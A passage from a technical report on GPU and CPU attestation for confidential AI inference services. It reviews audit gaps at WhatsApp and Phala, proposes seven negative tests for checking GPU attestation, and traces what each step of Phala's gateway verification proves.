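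NCC Group did not report the missing GPU check in any of its 21 findings, even though the two audits overlapped. The audits may have examined different code, or NCC Group may have described the intended design. Either way, a customer who reads that an audit covered GPU attestation can't tell whether the auditors saw the check run. A useful audit would include a bad attestation report and show the service refusing it.

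WhatsApp users can't check the GPU themselves. The app verifies a coordinating VM, which verifies the VMs that run the models, and those verify their GPUs. The user relies on the measured software at each stage, so the app can't detect a missing check at the last one.

Phala had a milder version of this problem. In January 2026 a researcher at Bluethroat Labs reported that its Trust Center, which shows customers a deployment's evidence, displayed GPU attestation data without verifying NVIDIA's certificates. Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) adds that the platform didn't enforce a link between the CPU's and GPU's evidence. Phala rated the issue low severity. The Trust Center now sends a nonce and verifies the result with NVIDIA's service, but the description of the fix doesn't mention the missing link, and Phala had not yet added a planned check of the GPU's mode at boot.

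The same update fixed a critical flaw in dcap-qvl, Phala's library for verifying CPU quotes. The library didn't require a check of the Intel program that signs quotes, so it could have accepted a quote signed by an unauthorised program. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* had left the library out of scope and recommended a dedicated audit.

### Seven tests on the reviewer's own hardware

Trail of Bits concluded that negative testing (deliberately giving a system bad inputs) could have caught many of the WhatsApp problems. Its auditors ran Meta's VM images on modified hypervisors. No published review appears to have tested each of the GPU checks this way.

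The reviewer needs two servers with the same model of confidential GPU, control of both hosts, and several GPUs in at least one server. The VM should run the live service's image, with invented patient notes and a test key in the key service. The results apply to the live service only if its quote has the same software measurements as the tested image, so the reviewer needs the provider to release the image. The firmware measurement may still differ, because cloud companies often supply their own firmware.

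Each test should start from a set-up that passes and change one thing, or the reviewer won't know what caused a rejection. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known issue in which GPU attestation might fail with a mismatch in measurement record 9. A reviewer who met this fault during the developer-mode test could mistake it for a successful rejection. Crashes don't count as rejections either, such as the kernel panics CENSUS got when it installed a newer driver than the deployment guide specified. Each run also needs a new nonce, because NVIDIA's service rejects repeated ones regardless of the change being tested.

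| Test | Condition | What a sound system does | Sign of a silent pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong nonce | Submit a genuine report made for an earlier nonce | Rejects it because the nonces differ | The service accepts the report, or compares it only with a nonce supplied alongside it |
| Second machine | Pair server A's CPU quote with a fresh report from server B, made for the right nonce | Rejects the pair, although B's report is valid | The key service releases the key, and the result contains the identifier of B's GPU |
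| Confidential mode off | Turn the mode off, reset the GPU and start the VM | Gets no acceptable report and releases nothing | The model answers a prompt |
| Developer mode | Select developer mode, reset the GPU and start the VM | Rejects the measurements and stops | The log records a failure, but the GPU accepts work |
| Duplicate report | Submit one GPU's report in two places | Rejects the repeated identifier | The overall result is true and the key service releases the key |
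| Missing GPU | Leave one GPU out of the evidence, first with it detached and then with it still attached | Rejects the set because the number is wrong | The service accepts seven reports for an order of eight |
| Reset after approval | Reset a GPU from the host once the service is running, then send a new prompt | Sends nothing until a new report passes | The service answers, and the verifier has no record of a second check |

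The reviewer should judge each test by whether the key service releases the test key and whether the notes reach the GPU, since a log entry shows only that a check ran. For example, Hess and colleagues found that a check on the model files in another part of WhatsApp's system could fail silently. Meta fixed this by making the main service depend on the check, and the auditors' tests confirmed that the service no longer starts when the check fails.

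In the second-machine test, NVIDIA's service should approve B's report, so the rejection has to come from the hash in the CPU quote or from a list of known GPUs. This test covers only a relay on the network. To test a relay on the bus, the reviewer would need a device that can pose as a GPU. It would be easier to check whether the driver's code compares the session and report keys.

The test with confidential mode off would also show whether the GPU returns a report that fails or no report at all, which NVIDIA's documentation leaves open. The reviewer should record which happens, because a policy that rejects bad reports may not handle a missing one.

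The missing-GPU test has two versions, one with the GPU detached and one with it attached but sending no report, because software that counts attached devices may detect only the first.

Services are most likely to fail the reset test. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, and a team that follows this description may have no code to handle a later session. The reviewer should run the test twice, first with the GPU left in confidential mode and then with the mode turned off before the reset. A service that reconnects without checking could pass the first run only because the GPU is still protected.

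An outside reviewer of a rented service can run very few of these tests, because the provider controls the GPU's mode, its resets and which devices are attached. If the service returns its GPU evidence, the reviewer can still send a nonce, check that the signed evidence includes it, and look for repeated or missing GPUs.

### Phala's procedure, check by check

Phala sells access to language models through a gateway, a program in a TDX VM that receives each prompt and forwards it to whoever runs the model. Phala's *Attestation* lists five steps for verifying the gateway. Its fuller workflow adds checks on the connection and on a signed receipt.

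| Step | What it proves | What the customer still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify the CPU quote | A key that Intel certified signed the quote | Intel, the server's physical security and the verifying software |
| 2. Match the nonce and the published keys to the report data | The quote is fresh, and the measured software vouches for the keys | That this software keeps the private keys secret |
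| 3. Verify the signature over the keys | The holder of the gateway's identity key approved them | Much the same as in step 2, because the identity key is in the same set |
| 4. Check the expiry time and the source | The evidence is current and names a code version and an image | That the named code produced the running image |
| 5. Match the receipt to a gateway instance | The receipt cites an instance whose evidence the customer has | That instance, unless the customer verified its quote too |
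| 6. Accept only the TLS key in the verified set | The connection ends at the attested gateway | What the gateway does with the prompt |
| 7. Verify the receipt | The gateway signed hashes of this request and this response | The gateway's statement about the company running the model |

In step 1, Phala offers a public service that decodes and verifies the quote, but a customer who uses it is relying on Phala to check itself. Running dcap-qvl locally is better, though it requires a version that includes the fix from early 2026.

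Step 4 takes the most work to do properly. The repository, commit and image digest are labels, and Phala warns that they aren't enough to establish trust. The customer has to recompute runtime register 3 from the event log and compare the application's configuration with the measured value. Even then, to know what the code does, the customer has to read it or trust someone who has. Phala also warns that viewing the fields with command-line tools such as `curl` and `jq` doesn't verify them, and it provides client software that does.

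The GPU is missing from all seven steps. *Attestation* lists ten fields in the gateway's report, and none of them is GPU evidence. The CPU quote describes the gateway, while the GPU belongs to the provider behind it. According to Phala, the receipt for a confidential response shows that the gateway verified this provider and bound the connection to it before forwarding the prompt. What Phala calls routed responses come with no attestation of the provider. If the hospital used this service, it should refuse routed responses.

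Even with a confidential response, the hospital can't confirm for itself that the GPU is genuine, that it is in confidential mode or that it is attached to the VM running the model. It would have to find the code for the verified version of the gateway and read it to see which GPU checks it makes. The hospital can't run any of the seven tests above through the gateway's report, except to check that the gateway's own quote contains the right nonce.

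Customers used to receive an Intel quote and an NVIDIA report in the same response, according to *Getting started*, an older guide to Phala's interface. With both, the hospital could check the GPU's certificates, measurements and nonce itself, but not the GPU's link to the VM. Phala also publishes the *Confidential Service Verifier Python SDK*, which checks Intel and NVIDIA evidence from other providers, including Tinfoil and Near AI.

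Phala also rents out GPU machines directly, and customers who rent them run the GPU check themselves. Phala's *Deploy and verify* describes a check that the GPU is authentic, that confidential mode is on and that the driver version is the expected one. Phala tells customers not to use the machine for confidential work if the check fails. The customer then prints the name of the first GPU the software finds, which shows only that the driver works. The guide lists binding the GPU to the CPU afterwards, under "Next steps". A hospital renting one of these machines should complete that step before loading any notes.
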